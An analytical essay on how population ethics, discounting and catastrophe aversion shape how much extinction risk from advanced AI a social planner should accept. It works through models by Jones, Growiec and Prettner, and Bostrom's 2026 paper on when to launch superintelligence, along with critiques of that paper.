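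Switching theories at a fixed ρ does change the advice. Take a ρ of 3 percent, γ = 1.5, and an AI that raises growth to 30 percent a year but is certain to cause extinction eventually. On the average view, the planner accepts this if extinction comes at least 196 years after the takeover. Under the total view with 1 percent population growth, the formula gives 296 years. If the population instead shrinks by 1 percent a year, it gives 147 years, because a planner who counts population size then gives the distant future less weight than one who ignores it. *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology* (Budolfson and Spears 2022) cites a projection that world population will peak around 2100, so neither growth rate is a safe assumption for centuries.

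The substitution also fails if the AI changes population growth, because ν then affects the two sides of the comparison differently. A higher ν does not always favour more people now, either. Lawson and Spears show in *Optimal population and exhaustible resource constraints* that when a resource can run out and the discount rate is low enough, a planner who gives more weight to population size can prefer a smaller population today.

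With ν set to 0, Growiec and Prettner's formula takes an average for each date and then adds up the dates. This is not quite the average view in the table above, which averages over everyone who ever lives and can favour extinction after one very happy generation. If each generation in the example counts as one date, the short future scores 10 + 0 and the long future 9 + 4, so a planner using the formula prefers the long future. The number of people alive at once does not affect the score, but humanity's lasting longer still counts in a future's favour.

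The other parameter, μ, represents aversion to inequality. It is used to combine everyone's consumption into a single figure before the planner applies u. Suppose one person consumes 4 and another 16. If the planner averages c^μ and raises the result to the power 1/μ, the figure is 10 at μ = 1, the ordinary mean, and 6.4 at μ = −1. As μ falls further, the figure approaches 4, so in the limit only the poorer person's consumption counts. Setting μ = −1 gives the same aversion to inequality as γ = 2, but leaves γ free to represent preferences about risk and time.

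The formula printed in Growiec and Prettner, however, adds c^μ across people instead of averaging it. The figure at μ = −1 is then 3.2, which is less than either person consumes. Two people consuming 10 each would score 5, half the score of one person consuming 10. Choosing μ in this form therefore also involves a judgment about how many people there should be. The simulations are unaffected because they set inequality aside.

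### When is a life worth adding?

Subtracting 5 from every life in the example reverses the total view's ranking, even though each person's comparison of the two futures stays the same. The constant ū in Jones's utility function works the same way. It sets the consumption level at which a year of life scores zero, and on the total view, adding a person who consumes more than that makes the world better.

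Adhami, Bils and colleagues (2025), in *Population and Welfare*, a paper Jones co-wrote, use this to measure the progress of 101 countries since 1960. If g_N is population growth and g_c is growth in consumption per person, then growth in total wellbeing, expressed as an equivalent rise in consumption, is

v(c)·g_N + g_c

In rich countries v is now about 5, so 1 percent more people count as much as 5 percent more consumption for everyone. Between 1960 and 2019, consumption per person rose sixfold in Japan and threefold in Mexico, but Mexico's population tripled while Japan's grew by 30 percent. Counting population growth as well as consumption growth moves Mexico from the 36th percentile of countries to the 88th and drops Japan to the 32nd. Adhami and colleagues claim that a great deal depends on the total view, but not that it is correct.

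The value of a statistical life implies that an American would want nearly 5 percent more consumption to accept a 1 percent shorter life. Their calibration also assumes that the same person would want 5 percent more to accept a 1 percent chance of never having been born. It is hard to see what evidence could support this, since nobody has ever faced that choice. On a person-affecting view, if the person were never born, there would be no one for whom that was bad.

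The choice of ū and γ determines which lives are worth adding under the total view. In Jones's log-utility calibration (γ = 1, ū = 6), a year lived on $40,000 has a utility of 6 and a year lived on $110 has a utility of 0.1, so 61 people living on $110 a year have more total utility than one person living on $40,000. At γ = 2, with ū reset to 7, the 61 people would each need about $5,800 a year to match that person's utility. Growiec and Prettner's minimum level of consumption, where utility is zero, would be less than a dollar a year on the same scale.

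A critical-level planner would subtract a further amount from ū, but only for new people. Living people's willingness to pay for safety determines ū for their own lives, but it doesn't show how good a life must be before creating it improves the world. A model with a single ū can't represent that second judgment, so it sets the critical level at zero.

### Jones's spending model

In the 2025 paper on safety spending, Jones takes it as given that AI will be developed and asks how much to spend on making it safer. A typical person with income y spends x on safety and consumes the rest, c. At the end of a ten-year period, the AI kills everyone with probability δ(x). The person maximises

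u(c) + (1 − δ(x))·β·V

where V is the utility of remaining life after that period and β discounts it by 1 percent a year. Spending should rise until the last dollar costs as much in lost consumption as it gains in survival, or u′(c) = −δ′(x)·β·V.

Without spending, the risk is 1 percent. Jones assumes that money can remove at most half of it, and that spending one full year's GDP would remove half of that half. Measuring x as a share of GDP spent every year for ten years, this gives

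δ(x) = 0.5% + 0.5%·e^(−6.93x)

A $10 million life is worth about 180 years of consumption at $56,000 a year. Ten years later a 40-year-old has 30 years left instead of 40, which reduces the 180 to 135, and discounting reduces it to about 122. With γ = 2 the condition for the best x becomes

e^(6.93x) = 6.93 × 0.005 × 122 × (1 − x)²

The solution is x = 0.158, or 15.8 percent of GDP, which lowers the extinction risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. The factor (1 − x)² reflects that each further cut in consumption reduces welfare by more.

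To count future people, Jones adds a term W_F = N_F·V_F to V. N_F is the effective number of future people as a multiple of today's population, and V_F is the value of each of their lives. Jones sets V_F at twice V, since a newborn has about twice as many years ahead as a 40-year-old. With N_F = 1, optimal spending rises to 29.5 percent, a bigger change than any other Jones tests, including doubling the risk. He describes this case as equivalent to tripling V, but an exact tripling gives about 27 percent. The published figure fits a calculation that reduces the value of present lives to account for the ten-year wait but leaves future lives at full value.

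Jones stops at one extra population. The last three rows of the table solve the same equation for larger ones.

| Future people counted, as a multiple of today's population | Share of GDP spent each year for ten years | Remaining extinction risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| 1 | 29.5% | 0.56% |
| 10 | 49% | 0.52% |
| 100 | 68% | 0.504% |
| 1,000 | 83% | 0.502% |

Raising the number of future populations from 10 to 1,000 means spending another third of GDP for a decade to cut the risk by about 1.5 in 10,000. Because N_F is an "effective" number, a value of 1 might mean one future population that counts fully or ten that count a tenth each. N_F therefore combines a forecast with a moral weight, much as ρ − νn does.

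When Jones draws the uncertain inputs at random, the average optimal spending is 8.1 percent of GDP with no weight on future people and 18.4 percent with N_F = 1. The share of simulations in which spending nothing is best falls from 33 to 15 percent. Jones's slides from August 2025 repeat both averages, and Gilson still reported the 8 percent figure in January 2026. The abstract of the published chapter keeps the main conclusion that spending at least 1 percent of GDP is justified in most cases, even without counting future generations.

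### Does a selfish baseline avoid the philosophy?

Jones argues that even the selfish version, with N_F = 0, shows we are very likely spending too little. This is persuasive as a lower bound, and Jones doesn't have to defend any theory of population ethics to reach it.

The lower bound depends on future lives being good on balance. If they would be bad, V_F is negative and the selfish figure is too high. Few people expect this, but Chevalier notes that not all philosophers agree that extinction would be bad.

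A lower bound is also less useful when it is zero. If the extinction risk is 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, the selfish planner spends nothing, whereas the same equation with N_F = 1 gives about 5 percent of GDP. At that risk, whether to spend anything depends on the weight given to people not yet born.

The label "selfish" also makes giving future people zero weight sound like having no moral view. Someone with a person-affecting view could care equally about all 8 billion people alive and still give no weight to the unborn. Nick Bostrom's 2026 model, the subject of the next section, counts only people now alive for the sake of argument. Jones's zero is a reasonable place to start, but a planner who used it to find the best level of spending, rather than a minimum, would be making an ethical judgment that unborn people don't count.

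### Objections to each view

The best-known objection to the total view is that it implies what Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* (2006) explains that, for any population of at least ten billion people with excellent lives, some much larger population would be better even though its members' lives are barely worth living. Jones's 61 people on $110 a year are a small-scale example. Growiec and Prettner point out that this would matter in practice if a very powerful AI maximised total wellbeing, because the AI could create such a population.

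Vast futures cause a different problem. Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, argues that what matters most in expectation is how our descendants develop over millions, billions and trillions of years. If so, even a tiny improvement in their prospects could justify almost any present sacrifice, as the spending table begins to show. The sum of future value can also fail to converge. In *The Paradox of Doom*, with no pure time preference and 1 percent population growth, a yearly extinction risk of 2 percent makes the expected future worth about 98 years of today's population. At 1.1 percent it is worth about 900 years, and below 0.99 percent it is infinite.

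Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, challenge the common inference that giving future people equal weight makes preventing extinction the top priority. If the population grows at a fixed rate whatever its size, a disaster that kills a quarter of people today also leaves every later generation a quarter smaller. Counting future people then multiplies the harm from that disaster and from extinction by the same factor. If the survivors instead rebuilt the population to its old level, counting future people would increase the harm from extinction much more than the harm from the smaller disaster.

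The average view avoids Parfit's conclusion but has consequences that seem worse. Under it, removing someone whose life is good but below average can be an improvement. In the example, adding one person with a wellbeing of −10 to the ten people at 10 lowers the average to 8.2, while adding ten people at 4 lowers it to 7, so adding the person in torment is better on the average view. The critical-level view has a similar flaw. With the level at 5, adding ten people at 4 subtracts 10 from the total, while adding one person at −4 subtracts 9. A person-affecting planner who counts only the living avoids both results, but would see no harm in an AI that was certain to kill everyone 150 years from now.

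Adhami and colleagues describe an argument for the total view. It assumes that a change is an improvement if it helps some members of a fixed population and hurts nobody, that inequality is never good in itself, and that adding a person who values living never makes the world worse. With some technical conditions, these principles imply the total view and rule out any ν below 1. At ν = 0.5, for example, ten people at 10 score 31.6, but adding ten people at 1 lowers the score to 24.6.

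In *The impossibility of a satisfactory population ethics*, Arrhenius (2011) describes results that seem to show that our considered beliefs about these cases are inconsistent. All of the results assume that a good theory must avoid the repugnant conclusion. One way to avoid it, according to *Repugnant Conclusion* (2013), is to discount the welfare of future people, which would give ρ another function. Budolfson and Spears instead reject the assumption. They argue that no plausible theory avoids the conclusion, including theories that philosophers had thought avoided it.

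They also think population ethics matters less to policy than people suppose. In climate policy, they argue, all plausible theories recommend cutting emissions about as fast as politics allows, so the disagreement has little practical effect. The same may be true of AI safety spending. In his slides, Jones suggests spending $100 billion a year, about a third of 1 percent of GDP. If governments will never spend much more than that, it makes no difference whether the ideal is 15.8 or 29.5 percent. The decision whether to build a dangerous AI has no such limit, because a planner can accept any extinction risk from zero to near certainty.

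## What follows if only people alive today count?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom is best known for arguing that humanity should prioritize preventing its own extinction for the sake of the vast number of people who could live in the future. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) instead asks when it would be best to launch superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, if only people alive today count. He states this person-affecting stance in the paper's abstract. He also sets aside what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as digital minds with moral status.

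Critics of AI often compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom prefers to compare it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, because everyone alive today will die within decades if nothing changes.

### The 97 percent result

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching now and never launching. People alive today have about 40 years left on average, which is roughly global life expectancy (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). If the launch succeeds, he assumes that medicine will hold everyone's yearly death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. This is about 0.07 percent, which implies a life expectancy of 1/0.0007, or about 1,400 years. If the launch fails, everyone dies at once. With an extinction risk of δ, launching lengthens expected life when

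(1 − δ) · 1,400 > 40, or δ < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97.1%

For the general case, let m₀ and m₁ be the yearly death rates without superintelligence and after a successful launch, and let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of a year of life in each case. A constant death rate m gives a life expectancy of 1/m, so the highest acceptable risk is

δ* = 1 − (q₀·m₁)/(q₁·m₀)

This is Jones's break-even rule for the one-time gamble, measured in years of life instead of utility from consumption. Jones halves the death rate, whereas Bostrom divides it by 35.

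The table shows the highest acceptable risk for different assumptions about life after a successful launch. In the second row, people gain only 20 years, perhaps because ageing turns out to be hard to stop. The third row adds a pure time preference (ρ) of 3 percent, which Bostrom uses later in the paper. To include it, we add ρ to both death rates in the formula.

| Life expectancy after success | Same quality of life | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
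|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |
| 1,400 years, ρ = 3% | 44% | 72% | 94% |

At a ρ of 3 percent, 1,400 expected years count as 33, and 40 expected years count as 18. Success then multiplies the value of a person's remaining life by 1.8 instead of 35. The 97 percent figure therefore depends both on leaving out the unborn and on weighting a year of life in the distant future the same as a year now.

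### How long to wait

Waiting may make superintelligence safer. Suppose the extinction risk falls at a rate s, so that after t years it is δ₀e^(−st). During each year of waiting, people get another year of ordinary life and the risk falls a little. But a share m₀ of them die before the launch, and ρ reduces the value of what the survivors stand to gain. Bostrom's planner launches once the cost of waiting matches the benefit, which happens when the risk has fallen to

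δ* = [m₀ + ρ − (q₀/q₁)(m₁ + ρ)] / (m₀ + ρ + s)

In this example, the initial risk is 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, so s is 0.105. The table adds Bostrom's refinements one at a time.

| Assumptions | Wait before launch | Extinction risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Safety progress only | 9.4 years | 19% |
| Adding ρ = 3% | 11.3 years | 15% |
| Also making life twice as good after success | 6.7 years | 25% |
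| Also adding curvature of 0.26 | 8.4 years | 21% |

Both very fast and very slow safety progress shorten the wait. If the risk halves every year, the planner waits only 3.9 years, because by then it is down to 3 percent. If it falls by 1 percent a year, waiting achieves so little that the planner launches immediately at 50 percent. The longest waits occur when the initial risk is very high and progress is slow. (In Bostrom's table, the wait for an initial risk of 95 percent and progress of 1 percent a year is 14.3 years, but his formula gives about 31.)

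Discounting delays the launch if superintelligence only makes life longer, since most of the extra years are far away. If it also makes life better, discounting also creates a reason to launch sooner, because an impatient planner dislikes postponing the improvement. When life becomes twice as good, raising ρ from 1.5 to 5 percent shortens the wait in this example from 7.7 to 5.7 years. Bostrom says this reversal depends on how much better life becomes, but his tables show that it also depends on safety progress. With an initial risk of 80 percent that falls by only 1 percent a year, the same increase in ρ lengthens the wait from 22 to 31 years.

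### Curvature over years of life

Bostrom uses the same kind of utility curve as Jones, but applies it to a person's expected total of discounted, quality-adjusted years instead of consumption. His γ therefore measures how fast extra years of life lose value, and is not comparable to Jones's. Health economists typically estimate it to be between 0.15 and 0.35. The wait in the example is between 7.7 and 9 years for any value in that range.

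Curvature has so little effect partly because Bostrom first discounts at 3 percent, which shrinks 1,400 years to 33 and leaves little for curvature to reduce. He may also be counting time preference twice. If the people in the health studies cared less about later years, their answers already include time preference, and the 3 percent discount adds more.

He justifies curvature by pointing out that few people would bet their lives on a coin toss to double their remaining years. Someone with a γ of 0.26 would refuse that bet but would still accept a 40 percent chance of dying today to double their remaining life. Many people would surely refuse even a much smaller risk. Someone who would accept at most a 10 percent chance of death has a γ of about 0.85, and without discounting would accept a 42 percent risk for 1,400 years instead of 97 percent. For someone who would accept at most 1 percent,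 the acceptable risk for 1,400 years drops to 5 percent. Like Jones's figures for consumption, these figures come from extending a curve far beyond the choices people actually face.

### The cost of waiting

Bostrom's model favours an early launch partly because of an empirical assumption, that people die at a constant rate. To give people 40 more years on average, he sets the annual death rate at 1 in 40, so about 200 million of the world's 8 billion people would die in the first year. But he also says that 170,000 people die every day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.8 percent. Most people die in old age rather than at a random moment, so far fewer would die during a short delay than the model implies.

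This doesn't change the 97 percent result, which depends only on life expectancy, but it does affect the timing. If we put 0.8 percent into the formula with safety progress only, the planner waits about 20 years instead of 9.4 and launches at a risk of 6 percent instead of 19. The best answer for people alive today is probably in between, because their death rate would rise as they aged.

Better medicine would also reduce the harm of waiting. Bostrom considers a case in which death rates fall to 1 in 1,400 as soon as superintelligence becomes possible to build, even if no one builds it. In one of his scenarios with an initial risk of 50 percent, the best delay then grows from 1.3 years to 6.3 years at a ρ of 3 percent, and to 14.9 years at 1.5 percent.

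### A pause at the end

Bostrom's advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning developers should move quickly until they have a system capable of superintelligence and then pause before fully deploying it. He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the actual system. In his main scenarios, the risk falls at 70 percent a year for the first 0.3 years after the system exists, 25 percent a year for the next year, 5 or 10 percent a year for the following five years, and 2 percent a year after that. A pause of 1.3 years therefore roughly halves the risk.

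The recommended pauses closely follow these assumed periods. Bostrom reports 56 combinations of scenario and initial risk, and the planner pauses in 44 of them. In 32 of those, the pause lasts exactly 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, the points at which safety progress is assumed to slow. So the advice to pause briefly depends mainly on a forecast about safety research. If the planner can also speed up the earlier stage, doing so is often best. For example, if the technology would take 20 years to be ready by default and the initial risk is 50 percent, the planner skips almost all of those years and then pauses.

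Bostrom adds that a badly designed pause could drive development underground or into the military, or become a permanent ban. His equations include none of these possibilities, and he says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

### Who is worst off?

The old have more reason to hurry than the young. Suppose one person expects to live 10 more years and another 60. Suppose also that the original 50 percent risk falls by 10 percent a year, with no discounting or improvement in quality. The first person would prefer to launch after about four months, at a risk of 48 percent. The second would prefer to wait almost 13 years, until the risk is 13 percent. By then the first person would have only a 28 percent chance of being alive.

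Bostrom's main model averages over such people. He then considers prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more if it goes to someone who is worse off. He argues that this favours an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose, and the old and sick can't wait for better odds. But whether the old are worse off than the young depends on how we count years of life, and Bostrom discusses four possibilities:

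| A person is better off with | Effect on launch |
|---|---|
| more years left | earlier, because the old count as worse off |
| more years already lived | later, because the young count as worse off |
| a longer total life | earlier in rich countries, unclear in poor ones |
| about 70 years, with little gain from more (the "full cup") | significantly later |

He rejects the second with an example. A 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30 unless they get a treatment that would let them live to 50, and there is only one dose. It seems wrong to him that the 10-year-old has a stronger claim just for having lived less.

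He also rejects the full cup, arguing that it seems plausible only because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value their lives, but weaker evidence about the value of life after age 1,300. On a strict version of the full cup, most of the benefit of living to 1,400 would disappear. If the only benefit left were a doubling in the quality of 40 years of life, the acceptable risk would be 50 percent.

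Bostrom doesn't quantify these effects. In a society of just the two people above, the best compromise is to wait 4.2 years if they count equally. Doubling the weight on the older person shortens the wait to 2.4 years, and doubling the weight on the younger one lengthens it to 6.8. "Priority to the worst off" can therefore make the launch earlier or later.

### Speed or safety

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) gives nearly the opposite advice. It estimates that each second of delay in colonising the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes our own, loses the potential for more than ten trillion human lives. Even so, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years, because galaxies last for billions of years and extinction would lose all of that time. A planner who takes the total view should therefore put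 safety ahead of speed.

In the 2026 model, with safety progress as the only refinement and an extinction risk of 20 percent, reducing that risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of about six months. The two papers describe different technologies, but most of the gap between their figures comes from whose lives they count. Bostrom already said in 2003 that a person-affecting utilitarian should emphasise speed, and balance the danger of extinction against the danger that people now alive will die of old age. The 2026 paper develops that remark in detail and doesn't retract the argument for safety.

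### Criticism and replies

Bostrom also posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, where he had a long exchange with critics. Jan Kulveit objected that people want things the model leaves out, such as happy lives for their children, a world that doesn't end, and a world they can understand. Another commenter argued that the person-affecting stance practically dictates the conclusion, since the rest of the analysis adds little if humanity should gamble almost anything on immortality for the present generation and only AI can provide it.

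Bostrom replied that the stance could hardly be more prominent, since the paper's subtitle is *Mundane Considerations for Existing People*. He would not endorse it as the whole of ethics, but thinks it could be one voice in a "moral parliament" of different views. The commenter answered that existing people also care about the future of humanity, so considering only them doesn't mean considering only how long and how well they live. This seems right, because the subtitle doesn't specify which of existing people's interests count.

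We can add this concern to the model. Suppose each living person values humanity's continuation as much as F extra years of their own life, and that nothing but AI threatens it. The highest acceptable risk in the choice between now and never becomes

δ* = 1 − (40 + F)/(1,400 + F)

The threshold falls from 97 percent to 94 percent if F is 40 years, to 49 percent if F is 1,400 years, and to 9 percent if F is 14,000 years. In the example with safety progress only, an F of 1,400 years raises the best wait from 9.4 to 17 years. Strong concern for humanity's future therefore overturns the result even if nobody counts the unborn for their own sake, though mild concern changes little.

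People also disagreed about how strong the concern is. One commenter pointed to falling birth rates and weak action on climate change as signs that people care mostly about those already alive. Bostrom agreed that parents' concern for their children favours waiting, but noted that children also have ageing parents. In the paper, he suggests the two considerations may roughly cancel out. He thought a wish for the world not to end belonged in a separate analysis of how to minimise extinction risk. He had planned one, but wrote that it "might never get done".

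Bostrom also argued that governments usually count even fewer people than he does, since they give little weight to foreigners or to people in future millennia. His critic cited nuclear waste policies designed for centuries ahead, and said that politicians would be horrified if everyone became infertile, even if everyone now alive lived happily. Bostrom's description fits the official value of life, which leaves out the unborn and often foreigners. But this shows only that his stance is common in government, and the infertility example suggests that few people would accept it in full.

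Olle Häggström criticizes the paper more harshly in *Full speed ahead!*. He calls the passage announcing the stance a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom disown reckless conclusions as mere results of a calculation. He also accuses Bostrom of setting up a motte-and-bailey, in which an author defends a modest claim when challenged while readers take away a bolder one. There is some basis for this. In the conclusion, Bostrom calls surgery the appropriate analogy without qualification, although a failed operation kills only the patient. On the other hand, the economics blog Marginal Revolution included the person-affecting stance when it quoted the paper's abstract in *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026).

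Häggström's other main objection is that Bostrom never mentions consent. He accepts that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, but thinks a solid majority of the world's population should have to agree first. Bostrom had told Kulveit that one can analyse the consequences of a choice without settling who ought to make it. That is true, but a surgeon still needs the patient's consent, however good the odds are. A majority vote would solve only part of the problem, because voters with 10 years left to live could outvote people with 60 and expose them to nearly four times the risk they would choose.

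## Is one chance of everyone dying worse than many separate deaths?

At the end of the 2023 paper, Jones points out that his planner treats a 10 percent chance of human extinction as equivalent to the death of 10 percent of the population. For any one person the two are equivalent, since both mean a 10 percent chance of dying. For a group they can look very different. Take 1,000 people:

| | Separate 10% risks | One shared 10% risk |
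|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 100 | 100 |
| Actual deaths | almost always between 70 and 130 | none or 1,000 |
| Chance that nobody survives | 1 in 10^1000 | 1 in 10 |

Jones's planner looks only at the first row. Someone who prefers the separate risks is catastrophe averse. Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, define this as preferring less spread in the possible number of deaths for the same expected number. They point out that standard cost-benefit analysis and the best-known climate models are neutral about the spread, so Jones follows normal practice.

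### The 97 percent objection

Bostrom's model is also neutral between the two. In a footnote, Bostrom says the extinction risk can stand for the expected share of humanity that dies at launch. One reader objected that the model would then approve of killing 97 percent of people, about 7.8 billion, to give the other 240 million 1,400 years each. This would average 42 years per person across everyone, including those killed, which is more than the current average of 40.

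The reader thought this deal plainly horrible, and a 97 percent chance of extinction even worse, because the deal would leave 240 million survivors who could have descendants and rebuild. The objection also applies to Bostrom's less extreme results. If the initial risk is 50 percent and falls by 5 percent a year, the optimal launch in the model with safety progress comes only when the risk has fallen to 32 percent, which corresponds to killing 2.6 billion people.

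Bostrom replied that 97 percent is only the risk below which launching raises life expectancy, and that this doesn't make the risk acceptable. He added that killing people by lottery may differ morally from letting technology advance, even if the consequences are the same. But most of us would surely still refuse a new technology that was certain to kill a random 97 percent of people as a side effect, even though nobody intended the deaths.

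His other reply is harder to answer. Some egalitarians care about unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances. Extinction has the same outcome for everyone, while a lottery gives everyone the same chance but leaves some people with 1,400 years and most with none.

### Fair chances, equal outcomes and catastrophes

Rheinberger and Treich explain the disagreement with an example from the economist Peter Diamond. Two people's lives depend on a coin toss, and the expected number of deaths is always one.

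| | Heads | Tails | Equal chances? | Equal outcomes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared fate | both live | both die | yes | yes |
| Fair coin | only Ann lives | only Bob lives | yes | no |
| Fixed victim | only Ann lives | only Ann lives | no | no |

A utilitarian planner is indifferent between all three. Diamond argued in 1967 that the fair coin is better than the fixed victim because it gives Bob a chance. His concern was ex ante equity, which is fairness in the risks people face beforehand. Ex post equity, which is fairness in how their lives turn out, favours the shared fate. An AI that kills either everyone or nobody resembles the shared fate, so neither kind of equity counts against it and only catastrophe aversion does.

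Diamond's view requires giving up part of expected utility theory. The fair coin and the fixed victim differ only if the coin lands tails, and even then exactly one person dies in each case. A planner who looks only at outcomes and doesn't care who dies therefore can't prefer one to the other. In Jones's gamble, where an average consumer stands for everyone, valuing fair chances doesn't change the acceptable extinction risk (δ*).

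In 1980 Ralph Keeney showed that a preference for spreading risk equally conflicts with catastrophe aversion. If Ann faces a 20 percent risk of death and Bob faces none, they can't both die. If each instead faces a separate 10 percent risk, the expected number of deaths is still 0.2, but there is a 1 percent chance that both die. Keeney's result assumes that the risks are independent, though later work relaxes this in some cases. The result implies nothing directly about δ*, because everyone already shares the risk from AI equally. But a refuge for a few thousand people would create the same kind of conflict, since it would make extinction less likely by giving some people a better chance of survival than everyone else.

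For each possible outcome, Marc Fleurbaey's 2010 measure finds the level of wellbeing that would be just as good as the unequal distribution if everyone had it. It then averages these levels across outcomes. Fleurbaey assumes that the planner should follow people's attitudes to risk when they all share the same fate, but not always when some will end up worse off than others. One version of the measure finds the equal level by averaging the square roots of people's wellbeing and squaring the result. If being alive counts as 1 and being dead as 0, the shared fate scores 0.5 and the fair coin 0.25.

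The economist Thomas Schelling gave a more intuitive case for shared fates. A family of four must fly, and one of four planes is defective, but nobody knows which. If they take separate planes, one of them is certain to die and the others will grieve. Schelling thought they should fly together, even though they would then have a one-in-four chance of all dying. By contrast, the American president and vice president travel separately because the country needs one of them to survive.

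Bommier and Zuber (2008), in *Can preferences for catastrophe avoidance reconcile social discounting with intergenerational equity?*, proposed a welfare function that can count against shared deaths. For a given outcome, it is

W = (1/ε)·[1 − (1−εu₁)(1−εu₂)…(1−εu_N)]

Here uᵢ is person i's wellbeing, and the planner averages W over the possible outcomes. The function treats everyone alike, but combines their wellbeing by multiplying instead of adding. If ε is positive, the planner is catastrophe averse. With two people, saving Ann is worth 1 if Bob is dead but only 1 − ε if he is alive, so each survivor matters more when fewer others survive.

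To see the effect on δ*, suppose that AI would double everyone's wellbeing from U₀. Let k = εNU₀, the strength of the aversion times today's total wellbeing. For a large population, the planner is indifferent when

(1−δ)(1 − e^(−2k)) = 1 − e^(−k), which gives δ* = 1/(1 + e^k)

The table compares this with the other views. In the last column, the AI is certain to kill a random share of people and double the wellbeing of the rest.

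| Planner | Highest acceptable chance of extinction | Highest acceptable share killed |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 50% | 50% |
| Values fair chances | 50% | 50% |
| Values equal outcomes (Fleurbaey, square roots) | 50% | 29% |
| Catastrophe averse (Bommier and Zuber), k = 1 | 27% | 50% |
| Catastrophe averse (Bommier and Zuber), k = 3 | 5% | 50% |

The planner who values equal outcomes would accept Bostrom's gamble, which is worth 42 years, but would refuse to kill 97 percent of people, because that deal is worth only about 15 months. A catastrophe-averse planner with k = 1 would do the reverse. So the extinction gamble isn't obviously the worse deal. The reader's argument depends on either catastrophe aversion or concern for the generations that extinction would prevent.

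Catastrophe aversion also has uncomfortable implications. A gamble that doubles wellbeing but carries a 40 percent extinction risk raises everyone's expected wellbeing by 20 percent, yet a planner with k = 1 refuses it even if everyone would accept. A defender could reply that people also care about humanity's survival, but then this concern belongs in their own utility and the planner doesn't need to add it. Population also no longer cancels out, so doubling it would raise k from 1 to 2 and lower the acceptable risk from 27 to 12 percent, although nobody's own prospects had changed.

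Bommier and Zuber's function also discounts the future without any pure time preference. Treat each generation as one person with wellbeing u, and suppose that humanity has a chance δ of dying out after each generation. The value of helping a generation then falls by the factor

(1−δ)(1−εu)

from one generation to the next. The first part appears because later generations may never exist. The second appears because early generations exist even in the worst futures, where humanity dies out soon, while later ones exist only if things have already gone fairly well. If δ and εu are both 1 percent, a generation 100 steps ahead gets 13 percent of the weight of the present one, compared with 37 percent without the aversion. If humanity were certain to last for a fixed number of generations, they would all get equal weight.

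This partly supports Growiec and Prettner's suggestion that extra aversion to extinction would simply add to ρ. But catastrophe aversion also lowers the acceptable risk of immediate extinction, which raising ρ doesn't reliably do.

### Did evolution make us averse to shared risks?

Growiec and Prettner cite the economists Arthur Robson and Larry Samuelson, who argued in 2010 that evolution should favour more aversion to shared risks than to separate ones. For example, 1,000 animals might each have an even chance of leaving two offspring or none. If the risks are separate, the next generation also has about 1,000 members. If the animals share one risk, it has either 2,000 or none. After ten generations of shared risk, the population has a 1-in-1,024 chance of exceeding a million and has otherwise died out, though the average is still 1,000. Collins makes the same point in *Impatience and aggregate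 risk* about a population that doubles or disappears.

Shared risk lowers a population's typical growth even when nobody dies. Suppose that a cautious type always leaves 1.9 offspring, while a risky type leaves three or one with equal probability. If the risks are separate, the risky type multiplies about 1,024-fold in ten generations, compared with 613-fold for the cautious type. If all members of the risky type get the same outcome in each generation, the type typically multiplies only 243-fold and falls behind. Heller and Nehama describe the general rule that evolution favours maximising the average number of offspring when risks are separate, and the average logarithm of that number when they are shared. They trace the underlying result to work by Lewontin and Cohen in 1969.

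The rule has exceptions. In *Evolved Attitudes to Idiosyncratic and Aggregate Risk in Age-Structured Populations*, Robson and Samuelson (2019) find conditions under which shared risk to fertility at young ages makes a population grow faster, while such risk at old ages slows its growth.

This may explain why we feel differently about the two kinds of risk, but a planner can't use it to decide how much weight to give the feeling. Taken literally, the rule would forbid any risk of extinction, since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. The theory also concerns competition between types, and if AI killed everyone, cautious and reckless types would both die. Selection therefore can't have favoured caution about that event specifically, though it may have favoured a general caution that also covers it.

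An evolutionary origin doesn't discredit the feeling either. Evolution presumably gave us both our dislike of pain, which almost everyone thinks a planner should respect, and our partiality to relatives, which planners normally ignore.

### What people prefer

Most people don't seem to be catastrophe averse about ordinary disasters. Rheinberger and Treich list 19 results from studies of choices that affect other people's lives. In 13, people tended to prefer the risk with the wider range of possible death tolls. In three they were catastrophe averse, and the other three were mixed.

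| Participants | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 222 people | Are 25 to 30 deaths worse in one London Underground accident or in separate ones? | 20% said one accident, 67% separate accidents |
| several hundred students | Reduce accidents that kill one person or accidents that kill 300? | over 70% chose those that kill one |
| 118 people | Sacrifice one person to save 99, or expose all 100 to a 1% risk? | 100 approved of the sacrifice |
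| 53 people, in a later study | the same choice | 42 preferred the shared exposure to risk |
| 53 people | Give 100 islanders a 10% risk each, or half of them 5% and half 15%? | 52 chose equal risks |

These answers may reflect a wish to treat people equally more than indifference to disasters. In the study of the islanders, people almost always preferred the option they considered fairer, and by Keeney's result the fairer option makes a very large death toll slightly more likely. The type of danger also matters. One study found catastrophe aversion for nuclear accidents, while another found the opposite for road accidents.

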